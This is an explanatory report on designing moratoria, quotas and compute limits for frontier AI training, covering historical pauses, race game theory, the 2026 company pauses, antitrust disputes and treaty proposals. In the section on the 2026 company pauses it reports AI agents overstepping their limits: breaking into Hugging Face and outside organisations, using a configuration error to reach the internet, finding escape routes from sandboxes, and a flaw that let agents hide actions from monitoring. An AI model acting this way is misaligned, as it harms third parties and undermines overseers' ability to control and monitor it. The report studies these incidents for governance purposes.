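# Designing pause and restriction regimes for frontier AI training

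## What moratoria, quotas and reserves are, and what frontier training requires

A restriction regime is a set of rules that limits an activity, and the arrangements for checking compliance, enforcing the rules and ending them. Governments have built such regimes for fisheries, whaling, nuclear tests, naval tonnage and ozone-depleting chemicals, and biologists have imposed them on their own laboratories. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and, more recently, heads of AI companies have argued over whether to build one for frontier training, the training of AI models at least as capable as the best existing ones.

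The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant work) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) bases its case for a halt on the dangers of loss of control over AI systems, misuse, war between states and extreme concentration of power. Critics mostly question whether a pause is feasible. For example, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that if the United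 States stopped alone it would delay innovation and hand China a large advantage (cited in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). At least one company has paused to a small extent. On 30 November 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

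### Three instruments and the parts they share

A moratorium, or pause, suspends an activity until a date, a finding or a decision. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, trace the word to Roman law, where an imperial edict could give a debtor more time to pay, and they place moratoria between consent and prohibition. Unlike a ban, a moratorium is provisional. Those who adopt one intend to review it, and may then prohibit the activity, let it resume, or let it resume under controls. In practice the distinction is less clear, and some campaigners use the two words interchangeably.

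A quota limits the total amount of an activity, and participants usually divide that total among themselves. A cod quota, for example, sets how many tonnes may be caught each year, and each fleet gets a share. A protected reserve closes an area or domain to the activity, or opens it only to declared and supervised work. The instruments combine easily, since a moratorium amounts to a quota of zero with a review attached, and a reserve can be a moratorium that applies in one place. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation that may go into training one model. It is not a quota, because under a cap alone developers could train any number of models just below the limit.

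Whichever instrument its designers choose, a regime needs seven parts:

- an object, meaning the activity or thing under limit, which an inspector must be able to recognise;
- a limit, which may be zero;
- an allocation of whatever the limit still permits (even a full halt has one, because it settles who keeps the chips and models they already own);
- detection, so that parties can check on each other;
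- a response to violations;
- exemptions, such as safety research or medical use;
- an exit, with stated conditions for raising or lifting the limit.

Herzog and Parson treat scope, actors and termination conditions as the basic characteristics of a moratorium. A moratorium can end after a fixed term, after an outside event or under a voting rule, and they warn that even a written ending may work only as a shared expectation when the time comes. They discuss enforcement less, partly because groups that bind themselves often have only persuasion to enforce with. By contrast, nearly all of the several dozen technical measures that Barnett and colleagues list for AI, from tracking chip shipments to protecting whistleblowers, concern limits and detection. They include reversibility among the aims of a halt but list no matching measure.

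### What a moratorium is for

People who call for a moratorium often don't say what it should achieve. Herzog and Parson compared twelve moratoria, seven from diplomacy and five from contested science and technology, and sorted them by purpose. Each purpose affects how a moratorium is designed.

| Purpose | Scope | Supporters | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a poorly understood risk | Covers the risky activity, spares the research that assesses it | Often include people inside the field | When assessment and controls have earned outside confidence |
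| Marking a conflict of principle | Disputed; opponents of the activity want it broad | Outsiders, acting through a government | Disputed; opponents hope to harden it into a ban |
| Helping a negotiation | Covers the tempting acts that could wreck the talks | The bargaining parties themselves | When they reach agreement, or never, if waiting becomes the accepted state |

The recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s belongs to the risk-management type. Some insiders joined because they shared the worry, while others may have judged that a voluntary stop would calm the public and keep harsher rules away. The suspension of fetal research in the United States arose from a conflict of principle, so no safety finding could have satisfied people who thought the work wrong in itself. Nuclear test moratoria and the freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica helped negotiations by ruling out acts that tempted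 each state but could have ruined an agreement they all wanted.

Only seven of the twelve cases fit one type cleanly. The other five, including whaling, mixed motives, which damages the process that follows. Principled opponents rarely have enough support for a ban, so they recruit people who worry about risk, and the coalition sets up a scientific assessment. If the assessment then finds little risk, the principled opponents have no reason to accept it. The 2025 superintelligence statement also looks like a mixed case. Its condition of scientific consensus on safety is about managing risk, but strong public support, its other condition, could be lacking for reasons unrelated to safety. An agreement between the United States and China to pause while they negotiate would be a bargaining moratorium, and its terms would need to be even-handed enough for both to comply.

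AI is also an awkward fit for the risk-management type. The geneticists could study laboratory containment without running the dangerous experiments. But Herzog and Parson write about deliberate modification of the global climate, where learning the risks requires field trials that differ from deployment only in degree. They point to a proposal that would apply the moratorium above a high threshold and allow research below a much lower one. Frontier AI is probably closer to the climate case, at least for dangers that appear only in the most capable models.

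### How developers make a frontier model

A large language model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, which are hundreds of billions of numbers that a program uses to generate the next stretch of text from the previous one. Pretraining sets the weights by having the program predict each next token (a short word or part of one) in an enormous body of text, then adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage, and Anthropic put it off from November to January while smaller research continued.

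Later training, or post-training, turns the result into something useful. Developers show the model good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards success. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. It can feed back into training. If models take over the research that produces better models, with less and less human work, the process becomes recursive self-improvement. A limit on training alone may miss much of what drives that process.

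FLOP measure the size of a training run. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying out gives

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

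An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing power, sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on such work. Sixteen thousand of them, about what Meta used, would need about ten weeks. OpenAI's GPT-3 took less than a hundredth as much computation in 2020, while the research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There appear to be no published estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers keep weights and training details private, so outsiders cannot say with confidence whether those models would have exceeded a given FLOP limit.

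All this happens in data centres, buildings that hold tens of thousands of chips on fast internal networks and draw power on the scale of heavy industry. A few dozen advanced factories make the chips. For that reason, Barnett and colleagues regard computing power as the main point of control. They cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's stock of AI computing would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. They treat restrictions on training, on post-training and on inference as separate capacities. A government that can only stop new training runs cannot restrict the use of dangerous models that already exist.

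A final training run is only one use of a company's chips, which can also run research experiments and serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical company disclosure in which 64% of computing goes to research into new capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research such as safety, with most of the rest used for safeguards or idle. In the paced version of the example, the capabilities share falls to 19% and the customer share rises to 51%, while the number of chips stays the same.

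### Why each party may prefer to continue

Suppose two developers, or two states, are evenly matched in a contest for a prize worth 10. If both pause, each keeps an even chance of winning it safely later, which is worth 5. If only one continues, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 10% chance of happening. If both continue, they rush, and that chance rises to 16%. Each party loses 20 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. Continuing alone is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, while the party that paused gets −2, its expected loss from a risk it did not choose. If both continue, each can expect 0.84 × 5 − 0.16 × 20 = 1.

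| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: 5, B: 5 | A: −2, B: 7 |
| A continues | A: 7, B: −2 | A: 1, B: 1 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (7 rather than 5) or continues (1 rather than −2). B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 5 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races this way.

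The numbers are invented, but the structure is standard. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the leader's payoff in such a race is the prize times the chance that its system behaves as intended, minus the damage times the chance that it does not, minus the investment. Because the damage is global, a party that pauses alone gives up the prize and is still exposed to it.

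Each party's best choice depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. If the loss from it is 50 instead of 20, continuing alone yields 4, less than the 5 from a joint pause. Pausing alone (−5) is still worse than racing together (−3.8), so each party would pause if it trusted the other to pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Promises backed by verification can be enough in this case, since neither side gains by breaking them. If the loss is above 70, each party should pause whatever the other does.

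Roussel and colleagues find the same shift in a fuller model, which adds the gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage and doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. Racing dominates when the states are nearly level. The model also allows a lopsided outcome that the small table cannot show, in which the leading state pauses out of caution and the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. The paper's case that a moratorium can serve a state's self-interest depends on leaders believing that losing control would be very harmful. Roussel and colleagues say that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

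The same mathematics can also support scepticism about pausing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 each per round, against 1 each for playing safe, so racing is better for both before accounting for risk. Over a whole game, the expected totals for mutual unsafe and mutual safe play are in the ratio 68 to 59, so mutual safety is better only if the accumulated risk of losing everything exceeds 1 − 59/68, about 13%. Someone who thinks the true risk is 1% will conclude that racing is best for both parties, and much of the disagreement over pausing is about how large that risk is.

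The penalty for stopping first is also open to dispute. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive calls a six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The penalty may be smaller between countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not closely follow American work. On that estimate, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers and would use up only part of the American lead.

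### What carries over from other regimes

Six features of an activity largely determine whether a lesson from one regime holds in another. The first is the number of actors, because every additional party must agree and be monitored. Frontier training involves a handful of companies, mostly in two countries, so in this respect it is closer to the naval powers of the 1920s than to the world's fishing fleets. The second is visibility. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a forbidden training run may look much like permitted work from outside. The third is the gain from cheating, which could be far larger than the gain from catching extra fish if the winner's advantage is close to what racers believe.

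The faster training methods improve, the sooner a fixed compute limit becomes outdated, because developers can get more capability from the same FLOP. Substitutes can help or undermine a restriction. A replacement chemical makes it easier for an industry to accept a phase-out, but a cheaper training method helps a developer get around a limit. A regime can tolerate fewer mistakes when the harm is harder to reverse. Some fish stocks recover after a bad decade, but nobody can recall model weights once they have spread.

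In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and judged none a perfect match. He chose them mainly because influential people were already drawing on them in debates about AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, advocates of open development drew on norms like those of the early Internet, and the 2023 pause letter paralleled earlier calls to suspend genetic experiments. Each analogy implies a particular policy, so choosing an analogy can determine the policy before anyone has examined AI.

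Precedents also support both sides of the debate over whether restrictions work. President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired the weapons, which is evidence against the claim that the spread of a technology can't be stopped. American export controls on encryption show that restrictions can fail and cause harm. Determined users got strong encryption anyway, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons during training, which depends on scarce physical equipment, and encryption afterwards, because the trained model is a file that anyone can copy.

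Vermeer concluded that a moratorium on AI research was unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risks, and noted that even many signatories of the 2023 letter had ignored it. He allowed that a serious incident might change this. His evidence on genetics is thin. It consists of one pause that held among a small community of researchers in the 1970s and later appeals that did not stop a Chinese scientist from creating gene-edited babies in 2018. Herzog and Parson's sample is larger but includes only adopted moratoria, so it does not show how often calls for a pause go unheeded.

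## Voluntary pauses by scientists and companies

The genetics pause of the 1970s is the best-known case of researchers choosing to stop dangerous work. It grew out of an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned in 1971. He intended to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Within two years other researchers had an easy way to cut and join DNA from different species. Many laboratories would soon be able to make such recombinant DNA, so one scientist's restraint would no longer be enough.

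### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They asked researchers to think hard before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but not to stop. Other genetics research continued as before. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

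That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 140 people came, most of them molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. They replaced the deferral with a graded scheme, in which riskier experiments needed stronger barriers. These barriers were either physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, mainly strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

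The general deferral had therefore lasted about seven months. NIH turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. From 1978 it loosened them repeatedly, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. Experience and experiments both supported the change. In one test in a maximum-containment laboratory, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found the modified bacteria far less dangerous to mice than the virus.

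Several conditions helped the pause hold without inspections. Few laboratories had the necessary skills and enzymes in 1974, and most of those that did depended on a handful of public funders. The only task was to write containment rules, and researchers had plenty of other work in the meantime. Academics earn credit by publishing, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to keep the result secret or reveal the violation. There was also hardly any industry to object, since Genentech, the first prominent company built on the technique, was founded in 1976.

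Compliance looked less secure once the potential rewards grew. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of the breach months later from a report in *Science*. The guidelines did not apply to private companies, although NIH encouraged them to comply.

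The larger gap was military, because the organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a secret weapons programme behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Among other things, the programme used genetic engineering to make pathogens resistant to antibiotics, which was close to the first kind of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer. It ran until the early 1990s, even though the Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning such weapons. The scientists' pause probably did not cause any of this, and the treaty did not stop the programme either. But good behaviour among academics who publish their work was no evidence of what a secret state programme was doing.

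### Influenza and gain-of-function research

Virologists began a similar voluntary pause in January 2012. Two teams, in Rotterdam and in Madison, Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After a public outcry, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, while continuing surveillance and work on naturally occurring strains. They planned to pause for 60 days but stopped for a year. In January 2013 they ended the pause for countries that had settled their rules on the research, while American-funded researchers waited a little longer for theirs. Again the group was small and its members knew one another, but this time it included the people whose work had caused the alarm. Many critics thought the researchers had spent the year explaining the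 research to the public rather than reconsidering it.

The next pause came in October 2014, when the US government, after several accidents at federal laboratories, halted new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. This is a type of gain-of-function research, a loose term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. The government asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects at first, but NIH later let ten of them continue, some because they helped develop animal models for MERS. The pause did not cover research with private or foreign funding.

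Whether the pause applied to a project depended largely on what counted as a reasonable expectation. In 2016 NIH decided that it did not apply to a bat coronavirus project that EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation, ran with a laboratory in Wuhan. As a condition, the researchers had to stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than its parent. NIH and EcoHealth later disagreed over whether EcoHealth had reported one such result on time.

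The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. Only a handful of projects went through that review. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order suspending federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House had a new policy, which officials had 120 days to write. The order also ended federal funding for such research in countries of concern, such as China. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including studies of tuberculosis, and the deadline passed without a policy. A funder can enforce a pause on the researchers it pays, but it can also leave them with no clear way to restart.

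### Requests and promises in AI, 2023 to July 2026

The March 2023 letter called for a six-month pause that was public, verifiable and common to all the key actors, and it asked governments to step in if developers would not agree quickly. No major developer paused. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5, but OpenAI was following its own schedule and kept extending GPT-4. Within six months of the letter, Google had released PaLM 2, Anthropic had released Claude 2, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, had announced a new AI company, xAI.

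Competition is one explanation, but the request was also hard to act on. The letter set GPT-4 as the dividing line, but OpenAI had not published the model's size or the computation used to train it, so outsiders could not have told which training runs were over the line. The geneticists had named particular experiments, and they had a funder ready to turn their conclusions into grant conditions. The AI companies had no equivalent funder.

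Later that year Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), proposed that test results rather than a date should trigger a pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons. When a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and tell the others, who would pause similar work. They would all study the failure and resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. In the weakest version, only public pressure enforces the pause. Stronger versions rely on a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law. The scheme stops less work than a general pause and ties the pause to a specific reason, but it needs tests that reliably detect dangerous capabilities and developers who will report bad news to rivals. Alaga and Schuett also noted that an agreement among competitors might break antitrust law.

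In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic unilaterally committed to pause training if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. No outside body enforced the original commitment, and Anthropic could withdraw it by publishing a new version of the policy.

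By July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies had signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement, which did not itself stop any training, acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

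### The company pauses of 2026

Accidents led to the first real halts. In July OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had suspended, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. The company still began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks, though less risky training could continue.

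OpenAI's second pause was broader and shorter. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It also stopped evaluations and internal work in which those models operated tools. The halt lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. For part of that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, so some agents were still running. They found unknown software flaws and escape routes to the live internet, which OpenAI says it closed. Two days into the pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Near its end, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in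 internal tests.

Outsiders could check little of this as it happened. Training restarted on 1 October, and OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluators, had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review therefore gave some independent evidence that the security problem was real, but there was much less evidence that the pause had solved it.

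Anthropic has delayed pretraining from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident, and in that respect it is the closest of these cases to Asilomar. The company says the delay is meant to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, that more than 100 others are following, and that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. Anthropic says it will wait longer if security is not good enough by January.

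A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the delay might be an ordinary gap in the schedule, with Anthropic having finished one round of pretraining and using its chips for post-training. Another replied that a faked pause would invite a whistleblower. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It also notes that in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its stock market listing, the company told investors it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic moved something. The prospectus is weak verification, but it is stronger than a blog post by the chief executive.

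Anthropic still released new versions of two other commercial models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November, though it held some newer models back from general release until its filters against misuse improve. Its share price rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. A stock index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. No rival visibly followed. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed humans, but UA.News reports no matching delay.

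Companies can also show restraint by delaying a model's release. Anthropic kept an earlier Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. But a company can still use an unreleased model in its own research, which may speed up work on the next one. Under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. The rule exempts safety, alignment and security research, and for now Anthropic decides which projects qualify for the exemption. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait from all developers.

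Outside evaluators working inside the companies could eventually make such rules easier to check. In September, Amodei promised to give them the same access as employees, and OpenAI said it would do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators. The newsletter thezvi welcomes the commitment but reports that neither company is giving full employee-level access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

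### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

A company that pauses alone faces the incentive problem of the race model, because its rivals carry on. If it persuades its rivals to pause too, it may face a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Each company is free to decide on its own to improve its product more slowly, but a joint decision to do so looks like a cartel.

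On 12 September Amodei published the first part of his essay, calling for the industry to coordinate on pace, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that customers therefore get less for their money. They cite the July staff statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier. Huamani notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking Congress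 or the White House for regulation.

Older antitrust cases suggest how a court might view a joint pause. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled. The alleged agreement delayed a safety improvement, whereas the AI companies say they want to delay a hazard. That motive may not protect them, though. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition led to unsafe structures. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition is itself harmful.

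The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, similar behaviour by rivals has not been enough to prevent dismissal without facts that suggest an agreement. Four executives publicly endorsing an essay may not amount to an agreement to train fewer models. Even if the case fails on that point, it could leave companies wary of making an actual agreement with dates and limits, which a coordinated pause would need.

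Amodei had anticipated the problem and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Both could be right, because companies can share security findings or admit evaluators without agreeing on the pace of development.

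Eleven days after the suit, on 29 September, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside evaluator and have a board committee oversee these measures. The accord contains no pause or limit on training. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common auditor or shared testing method. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026).

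The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this could be the most important part if it works as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. That seems optimistic for agreements on the pace of development. The Accord may make federal prosecutors less likely to object to the meetings, but private plaintiffs can still sue because Congress has not changed the statute. Congress could provide firmer protection by passing an exemption, or the president could do so by sponsoring an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participating companies a defence against antitrust claims.

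### How long a voluntary pause can last

In the pauses that worked, the people pausing had a task they could finish. The geneticists had to write containment rules, and OpenAI had to repair a faulty research environment. A pause within one company is also easy to enforce, because management controls the chips and needs nobody else's consent. The AI pauses have lasted between 11 days and several weeks, which is enough time to fix known security holes. Anthropic's current delay may run longer.

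Whether it is enough for anything more depends on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects the company to notice in time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If China were determined to race regardless, he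 would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

Another comment under StanislavKrym's post shows why even a worried company may not stop alone. Suppose its leaders think things have an 80% chance of going well if they build the most powerful systems first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If stopping hands the lead to the rival, it lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The leaders can believe there is a one-in-five chance of disaster and still see continuing as the safer course. Every company that trusts itself more than its competitors can reason the same way, and they cannot all be right. A short delay fits this reasoning as long as it is shorter than the company's lead. The leaders would need to know that their rivals had stopped too before agreeing to a longer one.

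## Choosing what to limit and where to set the line

Rivals must define what counts as stopping before they can agree to stop. People fear a model capable of great harm, but no instrument measures that capability directly. Negotiators therefore limit a measurable proxy for the danger, such as a warship's tonnage, the number of missile silos or the FLOP used in a training run. Everyone under the limit then has a reason to seek the same advantage in ways the proxy doesn't capture.

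### Battleships and missile launchers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning fleets of battleships that they could barely afford. In 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. A navy's strength depends on crews, bases and tactics as well as ships, but the negotiators limited what they could specify in numbers. They gave the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches in calibre. With a few exceptions, the five powers also agreed not to start building capital ships for ten years.

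The largest navies already had more than this, or soon would have, so the treaty named the ships that each had to scrap, dozens in all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a precedent for setting an AI limit below current practice. The battleship limits largely held. Apart from two ships that the treaty let Britain build, the three largest navies laid down no new battleships until 1937, after the treaty had expired.

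But the treaty let its members build any number of smaller warships, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. Most cruisers of the time were much smaller and carried 6-inch guns. All five navies began building cruisers to the permitted maximum, and some quietly exceeded it. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a limit for cruiser fleets. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan set total tonnages for cruisers, with a separate allowance for those with guns above 6.1 inches. Japan then built the Mogami class, which carried fifteen guns of about that calibre in mountings designed to take 8-inch guns later. Japan fitted the larger guns once the treaties had lapsed.

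The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, had a similar gap. It froze the number of launchers (silos and submarine tubes for long-range missiles) because satellites could count them, but it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see. The United States was already fitting three warheads, each with its own target, to its Minuteman III missiles and about ten to the Poseidon missiles on its submarines. The Soviet Union soon followed, and both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads during the 1970s.

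The effect of such a shift depends on the substitute. A heavy cruiser was a weaker weapon than a battleship, so the naval treaty still achieved some restraint. Multiple warheads arguably made the nuclear balance more dangerous, because one attacking warhead could destroy a silo holding several, which gave an advantage to whoever fired first.

### Candidate limits for AI

Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit computation instead because no developer can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is one of four things a regime could plausibly measure.

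| Object of the limit | What an inspector could check | How a developer might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | Chips used, hours run, training code | Better methods, or computation outside training |
| Chips per site | Buildings, power use, sales records | Hidden chips, or many small sites working together |
| Research methods | Code, publications, interviews with staff | Secret work, or methods too new to be on any list |
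| Speed at which models help build successors | Internal records of which model did which work | Using a slightly weaker model, or relabelling the research |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed limiting the capability itself. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The permanent ban would still require a way to measure whether a model had surpassed those abilities, and unless someone could predict that result, the banned model would already exist when it was measured.

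The limits in the table partly make up for one another's gaps. A limit on FLOP is hard to check if nobody knows where the chips are, and a limit on chips becomes less effective each year if researchers are free to find methods that need fewer of them.

### The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that combines limits on FLOP, chips and research methods. The United States and China would lead it.

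| Activity | Scale | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New training run | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| New training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Holding linked AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, in a monitored facility |

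A developer planning a run in the monitored band would have to disclose its code and expected FLOP and give inspectors supervised access to the training data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, so it could not use permitted runs to try out new algorithms. Each country would have 120 days to register its chip clusters and move them into declared facilities, although private owners could keep the chips.

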